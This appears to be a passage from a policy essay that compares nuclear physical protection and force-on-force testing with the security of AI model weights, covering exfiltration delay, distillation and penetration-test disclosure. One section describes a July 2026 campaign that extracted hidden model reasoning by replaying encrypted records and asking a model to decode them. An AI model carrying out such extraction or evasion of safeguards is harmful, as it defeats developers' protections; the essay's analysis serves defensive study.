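| Step | Chance of an alarm | Length of the step | Time left at the start | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the fence | 0.5 | 30 s | 330 s | Yes |
| Break open the building's door | 0.6 | 90 s | 300 s | Yes |
| Break into the strong room | 0.9 | 120 s | 210 s | No |
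| Load the plutonium and leave the site | 0.9 | 90 s | 90 s | No |

The thieves' chance of getting past the fence and the door unnoticed is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the probability of interruption is 0.8. If the guards win nine fights out of ten, system effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The strong room sensor is one of the best on the site, but it adds nothing because its alarm comes 30 seconds too late. If a stronger door took the thieves another minute to open, the alarm would come in time. With the same sensors and guards, the probability of interruption would rise to 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.98 and the effectiveness to about 0.88. An extra minute at the fence would not help, because the fence alarm already comes early enough and the strong room alarm would still be late.

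Thieves can choose their route, so the analyst repeats the calculation for every path and rates the site by the worst one. The number of guards matters as much as their speed. In an example by Snell (2014), also of Sandia, ten guards have a 0.9 chance of defeating seven attackers, but four guards have only a 0.06 chance, even if they always arrive in time.

The calculation is a teaching aid. The course's slides call this method of estimating effectiveness along a path "now-discredited", and analysts of real sites simulate detailed attacks instead. One weakness is that the calculation treats every alarm as either early enough or too late. Snell also describes a version in which an alarm that leaves the guards about as much time as they need has roughly a 0.5 chance of leading to an interruption.

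Timelines also work poorly for insiders. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in which an employee takes the material all at once, from protracted theft, in which the employee takes small amounts over days or weeks. Timelines fit abrupt theft fairly well, but protracted theft has long gaps between its steps, when the employee may be off site and guards can't intercept them.

### Slow connections as a form of delay

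The size of a weight file can delay its theft. The 1.05-terabyte model used as an example earlier takes 2.3 hours to copy over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, and 9.7 days at 10 megabits per second.

Suppose the developer's security team needs four hours to notice an alarm, decide that it is real and cut the connection. The thief finishes copying the file before then on the fast connection, but on the slow one, an alarm at any time in the first nine and a half days lets the team stop the copy before it is complete. If the alarm sounds at the start, the thief gets only 18 GB, less than 2% of the file.

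A longer transfer also gives the developer more chances to notice it. If monitoring had a 20% chance of detecting the transfer each day, the chance of detecting it within nine days would be 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. This assumes that the daily chances are independent, which is optimistic, because a transfer disguised well enough to escape notice one day will probably escape it the next.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, with ASL-3 in May 2025. It described them as preliminary and more experimental than its other new measures, many of which follow established practice. It expects the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed is very difficult, even for an intruder who has compromised much of its network. The company has also had to find out how data leaves its systems in order to introduce the controls, and it says the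 weights may eventually have to move to isolated networks.

OpenAI listed "egress controls" among its defences in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Neither company's announcement gave a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long the limits would delay a theft.

A developer that serves customers can't reduce outgoing data to almost nothing. If a million people are each receiving 35 tokens per second, at about four bytes of text per token, the answers total 140 megabytes per second, enough to carry the whole file in about two hours. Limiting each server's traffic would therefore delay a thief much longer than limiting the company's total traffic. A server that answers 40 requests at once sends only 5.6 kilobytes of text per second, so copying the file at that rate would take almost six years. A thief who controlled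 a hundred such servers would need about three weeks. Services that produce images or sound need higher limits.

Compression shortens these times. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 cuts the 9.7 days to 4.9. The developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version that would still be dangerous.

A thief might also take the file in parts, like an employee who steals plutonium a few grams at a time. A limit that resets every day, or applies to each account separately, does not prevent this, so the developer has to add up all the data that has left over several months. But delay reduces the value of stolen weights more than that of stolen plutonium. At 10 GB a day the copying takes 105 days, and by then an open-weight model may be able to do much of what the stolen one can. A slow connection can therefore reduce the harm even if nobody detects the theft.

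As at a nuclear site, security is only as strong as the least protected route. Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from copying the file to a portable drive and walking out with it, so the developer also has to control portable drives and the machines that accept them.

Stopping a theft of model weights can be easier than stopping one at a nuclear site, because software can cut a connection within seconds and guards don't have to defeat armed attackers. False alarms are the main difficulty. Cutting the connection may interrupt thousands of customers or an expensive training run, and staff who have seen many false alarms may wait too long to act on a real one.

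### Why a stolen copy cannot be recovered

Paragraphs 4.50 to 4.63 of Revision 5 cover missing and stolen nuclear material. The state should plan how to find it on and off the site, decide which organisations do what, and have them practise together. The operator should notice a loss promptly, for example through its stock records, and confirm it with an emergency count. It should then inform the authorities, search the site and, where the law allows, pursue the thieves beyond the fence. Once someone finds the material, the operator should secure it on the spot, return it to a suitable facility with the regulator's permission, and help with the investigation.

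All this relies on the material being in only one place at a time, so that when the police recover stolen plutonium, the thief no longer has it.

A stock count after a theft of model weights would show nothing missing. A register of authorised copies helps the developer spot unexpected ones on its own machines, but it won't reveal a copy in another country. The developer has to infer the theft from records of who opened the file and how much data left the network, and a skilled intruder may have altered those records.

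The thief can also make more copies before anyone starts looking. Seizing a drive with the weights on it gives the police good evidence of a theft but doesn't undo it. Even a thief who hands over every known copy can't prove that no others exist.

With plutonium, the amount stolen also matters. A group that robs Category II stores needs several successful thefts to collect enough for a bomb, so police who catch it after the second may still prevent it from building one. Model weights have no equivalent threshold. The danger from a partial file is not proportional to the fraction stolen, and a group with one complete copy can share it with any number of others, who then don't need to steal their own.

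Developers still have good reason to respond quickly. If an intruder has sent the file to a rented server, the hosting company may be able to block access before anyone downloads it. Once someone has downloaded it, the developer can only limit the damage. It can, for instance, warn governments and other companies. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the developer can also use its own copy to help software makers find and fix flaws before the thief exploits them.

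### Watermarks, tracing and locked copies

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer puts into the weights or the model's answers. If each copy has a different mark, the developer can tell which one leaked. The leaked Mistral model was a watermarked copy, according to Mensch. The mark could help to identify the source of the leak, but not to recover the files already downloaded. Further training may also damage a watermark. The developer can only look for one by examining the file or querying the model, which it cannot do if a thief runs the model privately.

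Tracing is similarly limited. Investigators can follow a transfer to a server, but they will learn little if the thief has moved the file to a drive or if a foreign state runs the model in its own data centre.

A stronger measure is to bind the decryption key to particular chips, so that an encrypted copy of the weights runs only on the developer's hardware. The developer could then destroy the key to make every copy encrypted with it useless, while keeping another copy for itself under a different key. This comes close to recovering the file, but only if the thief never gets the weights unencrypted, because the developer can't lock an unencrypted copy after it has been taken. A flaw in the chips could expose the unencrypted weights, and so could researchers who work with them on ordinary machines.

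### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can transfer much of the other model's ability without access to its weights. CNAS (2026), the Washington institute that estimated chip smuggling, treats this as a separate route from industrial espionage and notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the model.

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disputed practice is adversarial distillation, which means distilling someone else's model without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the resulting model may have the original's core abilities without its safety measures.

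The practice can be extensive. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. If each answer were 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the text would total about 128 GB, roughly an eighth of the 1.05-terabyte file. It would leave as ordinary customer traffic, which limits on outgoing data have to allow.

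Detection and delay fit distillation badly because the theft has no point of completion. An unfinished copy of the weights may be useless, but each answer collected from the model is useful training data by itself. A developer that stops a distillation campaign halfway can't take back what the other company has already collected.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were distilling leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies said six companies had been doing so for almost two years, according to Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold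 back Chinese AI. Moonshot had already denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

Some researchers think the alarm about distillation is exaggerated. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry-standard technique and its use on closed models a long-standing grey area. It points out that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models owe much to distillation from Chinese open-weight models, and that xAI has distilled OpenAI's models. This is a fair objection to treating all distillation as theft, but a weaker defence of companies that use thousands of fraudulent accounts or try to extract reasoning that the developer has hidden.

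That hidden reasoning consists of the intermediate steps a model produces before it answers. It can contain information that the answer leaves out, so it is valuable for training. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an attempt to extract it in July 2026. OpenAI gives customers' software an encrypted record of the reasoning to send back with the next request. The operators copied these records into other conversations and asked a model to write them out in plain text, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. On 24 and 25 July they made 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 accounts. OpenAI has not said how often they succeeded. It traced the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether a single group was behind all of it.

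### What OpenAI's defences achieved

On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published the results of its new protections. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the company reports a test in which automated attackers tried to extract hidden reasoning and adapted to the defences as they went. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives the success rates for two kinds of attack:

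| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI trained the new model to refuse such requests and uses separate programs to check requests and answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the company now ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

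The improvement is large, although OpenAI ran the test itself and used only six attacker models. It also measured only the extraction of hidden reasoning, and a rival can still train on the answers that every customer sees.

OpenAI tested how much a model's hidden reasoning adds to distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. It trained two copies of the same model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, giving one copy the exact reasoning and the other only summaries. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy given the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only at the largest computing budget tested, and the copy given summaries did better at smaller budgets. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to remove some of the benefit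 of distillation, but probably not most of it.

Another defence is to make a model's answers worse as training data while keeping them useful to customers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to do this by changing how the model chooses its words. In one test, with the original model's accuracy at 80%, the method reduced the accuracy of models trained on its answers from 62% to about 45%. Some of the altered text looked odd, with bits of computer code in school mathematics problems. In a talk on the paper, the speaker expected that people could get around the method by filtering the answers.

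Closing suspicious accounts does not stop distillation either. Tom's Hardware reports that developers can buy records of conversations from other services whose users had legitimate access to the model. Those users' behaviour would not have looked like distillation.

### Grading access as well as storage

RAND's security levels cover imitation, but most of their measures protect the weight file. Isolated networks, vetted staff and armed guards do little to stop a customer from distilling the model by training another one on its answers. If a developer sells access to millions of people, the model is therefore about as exposed to distillation at SL5 as at SL2.

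A developer could set up a second scale for access, alongside its security levels for weights. It might sell a weaker model to anyone, require identity checks and limit the number of requests for a stronger one, and offer the most dangerous model only to a few vetted customers. The same capability thresholds could determine a model's level on both scales, but the developer would have to choose the two levels separately. For example, outsiders have almost no way to distill a model that nobody outside the company can use, but its weights may need the strictest protection.

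Restricting access to a model costs more in lost sales than protecting the file does, and it keeps useful models from honest customers. But if a rival distils a model's hacking ability and publishes the resulting weights, criminals can use that ability no matter how well the developer guards the original file.

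## Testing protection with mock attacks

Any estimate of how well a site would stop thieves rests on assumptions, for example that the alarms work and the guards arrive within four minutes. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the site has a fence, a camera and enough guards, but not whether the guards look at the camera when an alarm sounds or believe the alarm. Paragraph 4.49 of Revision 5 therefore recommends that Category I sites test how well their protection works at least once a year, for example through force-on-force exercises.

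In the United States, the NRC reports that mock attacks continue to reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans", even at plants that have held several before. For instance, inspectors watching the exercises have advised plants on how their guards could avoid shooting each other.

### How an American exercise works

The NRC has run force-on-force exercises at power reactors since 1991. Each plant had one about every eight years before September 2001, and has had one every three years since late 2004. The agency also runs them at the two commercial fuel plants that hold Category I material, in Virginia and Tennessee. The mock attackers try to sabotage the reactors, and at the fuel plants they may also try to steal uranium.

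The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the procedure as it stood in 2025. Inspectors first spend a week at the site, studying the guards' positions and the plan for defending the plant. They also hold tabletop drills, working through possible attacks using a model of the site. The inspectors then design mock attacks on the weak points they have noticed, with serving special forces soldiers advising them.

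Each attack on a reactor has a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or the spent fuel. For example, if either of two pumps can cool the core, the attackers have to destroy both.

In the two weeks before the inspectors return, the mock attackers plan and rehearse. The operator prepares instructions for the controllers, who accompany both sides and rule on simulated events such as explosions. The operator can also object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat (DBT).

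During the exercise, one group of guards keeps protecting the plant while another fights the mock attackers. Both sides use weapons that fire blanks and laser beams, and sensors on each person's equipment register hits. Afterwards the operator criticises its own performance, and the inspectors check whether it has recognised its mistakes. If the exercise reveals a serious weakness, the operator adds temporary protection while it works on a permanent solution.

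### How often the guards fail

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel plant. Each should have included two exercises, but bad weather and a government shutdown prevented three of the 36.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their strategy and protected the target | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
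| Ineffective | The guards failed to protect the target as planned | 2 |
| Indeterminate | A problem with the exercise made the result unreliable | 0 |

The failure rate was therefore 2 out of 33, or about 6%, rising to 9% if the marginal result counts as a failure. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. It classed all of them as findings of very low security significance. That label is surprisingly mild, because the mock attackers in such an exercise may have "destroyed" every target needed to damage a reactor.

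In the 1990s, NRC teams found significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants they tested. Protection has probably improved, since plants have added barriers and guards, but the tests have also changed, so the earlier and later rates aren't directly comparable.

A good national record also says little about one plant. Suppose its guards would lose to one in ten of the attacks that the DBT allows. If inspectors chose attacks at random, the guards would win two exercises in a row with a probability of 0.9², or 81%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one defeat, inspectors would need 29 exercises:

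1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%

At two exercises every three years, this would take more than 40 years. Inspectors do better than this in practice because they aim at weak points, and operators hold their own exercises every year. But a plant that has won its last two exercises may still have a serious weakness that neither attack exploited.

Mock assaults also miss most digital problems. Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects fewer cybersecurity findings as the plants' fairly new programmes mature.

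### Leaked scenarios at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for American nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy owns the complex and tests its own sites. In June 2003, the guards at Y-12 defended it against four simulated attacks. A computer model had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

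*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the DOE Office of Inspector General, confirmed a suspicion that a mock-attack test had been compromised. The day before the test, two of the participating guards had watched computer simulations of all four attacks. They denied that this had influenced them, but the inspectors concluded that the results were unreliable.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been passing on secret details of tests since the mid-1980s, such as which building and wall the attackers would choose. Guards had parked trucks in useful places beforehand, and managers had replaced weaker guards with better ones. To avoid being "killed", some participants had disabled their laser sensors by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

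The inspectors found the testimony credible but had no documents to confirm it. Two employees named by witnesses denied leaking information. Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, had also helped plan the tests in detail, and the inspectors recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement.

Guards have an incentive to cheat, because a poor result can cost their employer money and a leaked scenario makes a good result much more likely. The department noticed a problem in 2003 only because it could compare the result with an independent prediction from a computer model. Without that prediction, the guards' four victories would have looked like proof of excellent security.

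### The 2012 intrusion

On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds most of the American stockpile of highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the building and beat on its wall with a hammer. A guard took about 20 minutes to arrive, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, a watchdog group in Washington.

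The site was spending about $150 million on security that year, and it had the fences, sensors and armed guards that a checklist would call for. But the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Another camera did show the intruders, but the guard operating it didn't notice them. A second guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Others heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first guard to reach the intruders stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call and noticed them only when they came over to surrender.

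Testing had failed to reveal much of this. Staff checked only that the security equipment was sending a signal, not that all its functions worked. One function that would probably have detected the intruders immediately was broken, and nobody knew for how long. A review two months earlier had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system, not the people who had to respond. The site's good ratings came largely from quarterly reports that relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

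Contractors and federal officials already knew about some of the faults from a daily list of broken equipment, but they had not worked out the combined effect of those faults. Federal officials said that under the contractor oversight system at the time, they could not insist on repairs if the contractor had a substitute in place, such as a guard who would go and check.

In August, after the intrusion, inspectors came to the site to test the guards. The night before a written test, they found a copy of it in a patrol vehicle and had to rewrite it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) investigated the leak. According to the office's *Special Report*, the email that sent the test to the site asked for comments on the questions but gave no specific instructions to keep them from the guards.

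### Advance notice and hired attackers

Critics have long objected that plants know in advance about mock attacks, as they would not with a real one. In 2003 the GAO found that plants had used more guards or stronger barriers than usual during earlier NRC exercises, and that some mock attackers had carried rubber guns.

The NRC still gives operators notice of mock attacks. Its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that they need time to organise two sets of guards and keep everyone safe. This is a good reason to announce the date, because guards with live ammunition might otherwise shoot the mock attackers, but it doesn't justify revealing the plan of attack to the guards. Some of the operator's staff have to see the plan to prepare the controllers' instructions, so the test depends on their keeping it secret, as it did at Y-12.

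A site that knows the date in advance can also put its best people on duty. Oak Ridge later adopted a partial remedy, in which organisers record where every guard is at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions. This makes it harder to hold extra guards in reserve, though managers can still change the rota.

The other old complaint is about who plays the attackers. Before September 2001, they often included guards from the same plant or other plants, as well as members of state police tactical teams. In 2004 the nuclear industry set up a permanent team and hired Wackenhut to manage it, the same year the inspectors published their findings about Wackenhut's guards at Y-12. Wackenhut also guarded many of the reactors the team would attack, so attackers who did well might embarrass their own employer.

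The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* acknowledged that people might see a conflict of interest, but said that the agency designed, ran and evaluated the exercises itself, observed the mock attackers throughout, and allowed none of them to take part at their home site. These precautions make it hard for the attackers to lose on purpose in an obvious way, but are less effective against a team that doesn't try its hardest.

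The nuclear industry still manages the mock attackers. Its lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, runs one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run another. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both teams.

### The American rules after 2026

The NRC is giving up direct control of the exercises at power reactors. In January 2026 it cut the number it leads in each three-year cycle from two to one and added closer observation of one exercise led by the operator. In February its staff proposed further changes in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), and the commissioners approved most of them in April.

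Operators may now write much of the attack scenario, but the NRC still chooses the target and the direction of attack and must approve the finished scenario. The industry is developing a scoring method that would limit how many of the DBT's features one scenario may combine. NRC staff plan to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary.

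The terms "effective" and "ineffective" will disappear, and a defeat will no longer count as a violation in itself. The staff argue that these labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes about scenarios. Without them, the annual report to Congress cannot give a failure rate, so the public will lose one of the few numbers it has on how well the guards perform.

The NRC's staff had wanted two NRC-led exercises per cycle, because a single one may end quickly or test only one kind of attack. The commissioners' April 2026 memo keeps the number at one. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the agency will only observe an exercise that the operator conducts. The operator may then also have to provide the laser equipment and the mock attackers.

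Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said operators know their plants better than the agency does, so their help would make the scenarios more realistic. He also expected both sides to learn more once they no longer worried about who won. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman called the future exercises "stage-managed" and compared them to professional wrestling. He argued that they breach a 2005 law that requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest in the exercises.

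Groom's argument about local knowledge supports letting operators help with scenarios, but not letting them run the whole exercise. The NRC's lawyers did not object to the staff's proposal, but that proposal kept agency-led exercises. At Y-12, the guards' employer had helped plan the test, and somebody leaked it. Inspectors who watch only the final exercise might not notice such a leak.

The changes don't automatically apply to the two fuel plants with Category I material, where theft is the main concern. The staff intend to extend the changes to those plants where appropriate.

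### What AI developers disclose

AI companies use the term "red team" for two kinds of testers. Some try to make a model give dangerous answers, and companies publish many of their results. Others try to break into the company itself, as in a penetration test. Only this second group's work shows how hard it would be to steal the weights, and companies publish very little of it.

RAND's security levels require mock attacks from SL2 upwards. The security measures in the European Code of Practice include frequent red-teaming of networks and physical access, and tests of staff integrity. Neither requires a company to tell the public what the testers found.

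The three largest developers have said this much about attacks on their own systems:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | SpecterOps, an outside security firm | Independent experts, according to the ASL-3 standard of May 2025 | The company's own red team |
| Scope | Corporate, cloud and production systems | "Broadly scoped" | The company in general |
| Frequency | Continuous | Periodic, with no fixed interval | Not public |
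| Results for model weights | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| State attacker simulated | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, in general terms |

OpenAI announced its tests in March 2025 but did not say whether the testers tried to reach the weights, enter buildings or deceive employees. At the same time, it raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for outsiders who report a security flaw. Such rewards attract many testers, but programme rules normally forbid break-ins and attempts to trick staff.

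Google said in 2023 that its red team imitates attackers ranging from lone criminals to states. More than ten years ago, by the company's account, the team sent employees plasma globes, decorative lamps that plug into a computer, as work anniversary gifts. The globes gave the team access to the employees' computers, which it used to reach secret designs for Google's smart glasses. An attack on model weights could begin the same way, but Google is not known to have described a similar operation against its Gemini models.

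No leading developer is known to have publicly reported a test in which someone tried to steal its weights, let alone one that imitated a top-priority state operation. Developers have good reason to keep the details secret, as nuclear operators do, but the NRC has published how many exercises the guards lost. A developer could similarly report how many times testers tried to take its weights in a year, how often they succeeded and what kind of attacker they imitated, without revealing specific flaws.

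Business customers can often see a summary of a penetration test if they agree to keep it confidential. These summaries usually cover the product they are buying, not the research systems that hold the newest weights.

Outsiders have sometimes provided better evidence. When three Hacktron AI researchers reached OpenAI's shared code repository in July 2026, they used a route that the company's own tests had missed, or that the company had found but not yet closed. OpenAI says the repository contains no weights, so the break-in doesn't show that a thief could have stolen them.

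### Audits and embedded evaluators

Companies' own policies provide for few independent checks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers they assessed a score of zero for involving internal auditors. Outside checks are coming, but none of the major ones is primarily a test of weight security.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If auditors only have to compare a company's conduct with its published framework, they may confirm that it ran a penetration test without checking whether the testers got the weights. A company that promised little would also pass more easily. To learn whether the protection works, auditors would have to run a mock attack themselves or see the full results of someone else's.

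In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The controls could include protection for model weights, but the reported terms do not mention mock attacks. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

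Embedded evaluators, who come from an outside organisation but work inside the company, could observe its AI development more closely than an annual visitor could. Amodei proposed them the same month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

The nuclear equivalent is the resident inspector, who works at a power plant all year. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes a new programme in which these inspectors watch daily security operations and check that the plant follows its procedures. Someone in that position at an AI company might notice that staff routinely ignore an alarm or that an old copy of the weights is still online.

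However, watching a company's defences is different from attacking them, and the evaluators' main job is likely to be assessing the models. Observers also need some authority. Officials at Y-12 read about broken equipment every day but felt unable to demand repairs. Every evaluator with broad access is also another potential insider threat, so a company that admits evaluators has to vet them and limit what they can copy.

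### Fixed scenarios and open searches

A force-on-force exercise has a fixed scenario, in which attackers of a given strength try to reach a given target. The result is fairly clear, and inspectors can compare it with results from other sites. But the exercise doesn't test routes that the planners didn't think of.

Penetration testers usually have more freedom to search for a way in. They may find a forgotten server, or an account with more access than it needs, that no planner would have put in a scenario. If they find nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because they may have lacked time or skill. Their contract may also exclude suppliers, customer data or attempts to bribe employees, which are limits a thief would ignore.

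Developers could get a clear pass or fail result by asking testers to steal a dummy file with the same size and protection as the weights. If a limit on outgoing data makes the full theft too slow to finish during the test, testers can measure their transfer rate and calculate how long the whole file would take. This calculation doesn't show whether the security team would have noticed the transfer before it finished, so at least some tests need to run for months.

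A network also needs testing more often than a fence, which changes little in a year. Engineers may change software every day, and one change can open a new route to the weights. Developers can afford frequent tests because they don't require dozens of people in laser vests, as live tests at nuclear sites do. One such test at Y-12 in 2003 cost between $50,000 and $85,000. A developer could also use AI models that are good at hacking to probe its systems continuously, but it would need to confine them carefully to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

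Under EU rules, the most important banks and other financial companies already face a stricter version of this testing, with a simulated attack at least every three years. The testers work from intelligence about real attackers, target systems in live use and spend at least 12 weeks on the active phase. Only a small group inside the company knows about the test, so the defenders can't prepare for it. This approach would suit an AI developer better than a copy of the NRC's exercise, although three years is a long interval for software.

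Neither kind of test can reproduce an OC5 attacker. Nuclear exercises aren't meant to, because the DBT excludes the strongest enemies, which are the state's responsibility. Penetration testers work for weeks or months and have to obey the law. They can't spend $1 billion, place an agent in the research team years in advance or secretly alter chips at the factory. Even a government team would hesitate to use its most valuable undisclosed software flaws in an exercise, since the developer would then learn about them.

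Testers can imitate such an attacker more closely by starting with what the attacker might already have achieved. For example, a developer can give them an administrator's account, or switch off one layer of defence to represent an unknown flaw in it. The developer should do this on a replica with dummy weights, because weakening the real system would make the real weights easier to steal.

For SL5, which requires eight independent layers, the developer could switch off each layer in turn and see whether the other seven stop the testers. A state might also defeat two layers at once, so the developer could test all 28 possible pairs as well. If testers steal the dummy weights with only one layer switched off, the developer's claim to have eight independent layers is wrong. If they fail in all 36 cases, the claim becomes more plausible, but the developer still won't know whether the other five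 layers would stop a state that had defeated three.
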